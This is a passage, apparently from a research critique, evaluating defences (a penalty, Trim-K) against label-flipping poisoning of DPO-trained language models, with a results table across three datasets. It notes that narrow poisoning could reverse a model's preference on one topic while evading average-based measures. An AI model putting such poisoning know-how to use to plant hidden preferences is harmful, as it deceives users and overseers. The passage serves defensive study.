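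| Dataset and corruption fraction | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Reddit, 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic HH, 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic HH, 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback, 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback, 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

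With 5% of labels flipped, the penalty moved the model further from the clean one than the attack did, and plain Trim-K did not help. At 0.3%, an attack on the model's overall behaviour should do even less damage, while the penalty would do about as much harm as before. These averages over all prompts are a poor measure of a narrow attack, which could reverse the model's preference on one topic and hardly change its choices elsewhere.

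The defender also has to choose K without knowing the number of flips. Yang and colleagues fixed the corruption fraction at 20% and picked the K that brought each model closest to a model trained on clean labels, which a real defender would not have. For Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K without the penalty, the best K in 16 of 18 runs was 0, which means no trimming.
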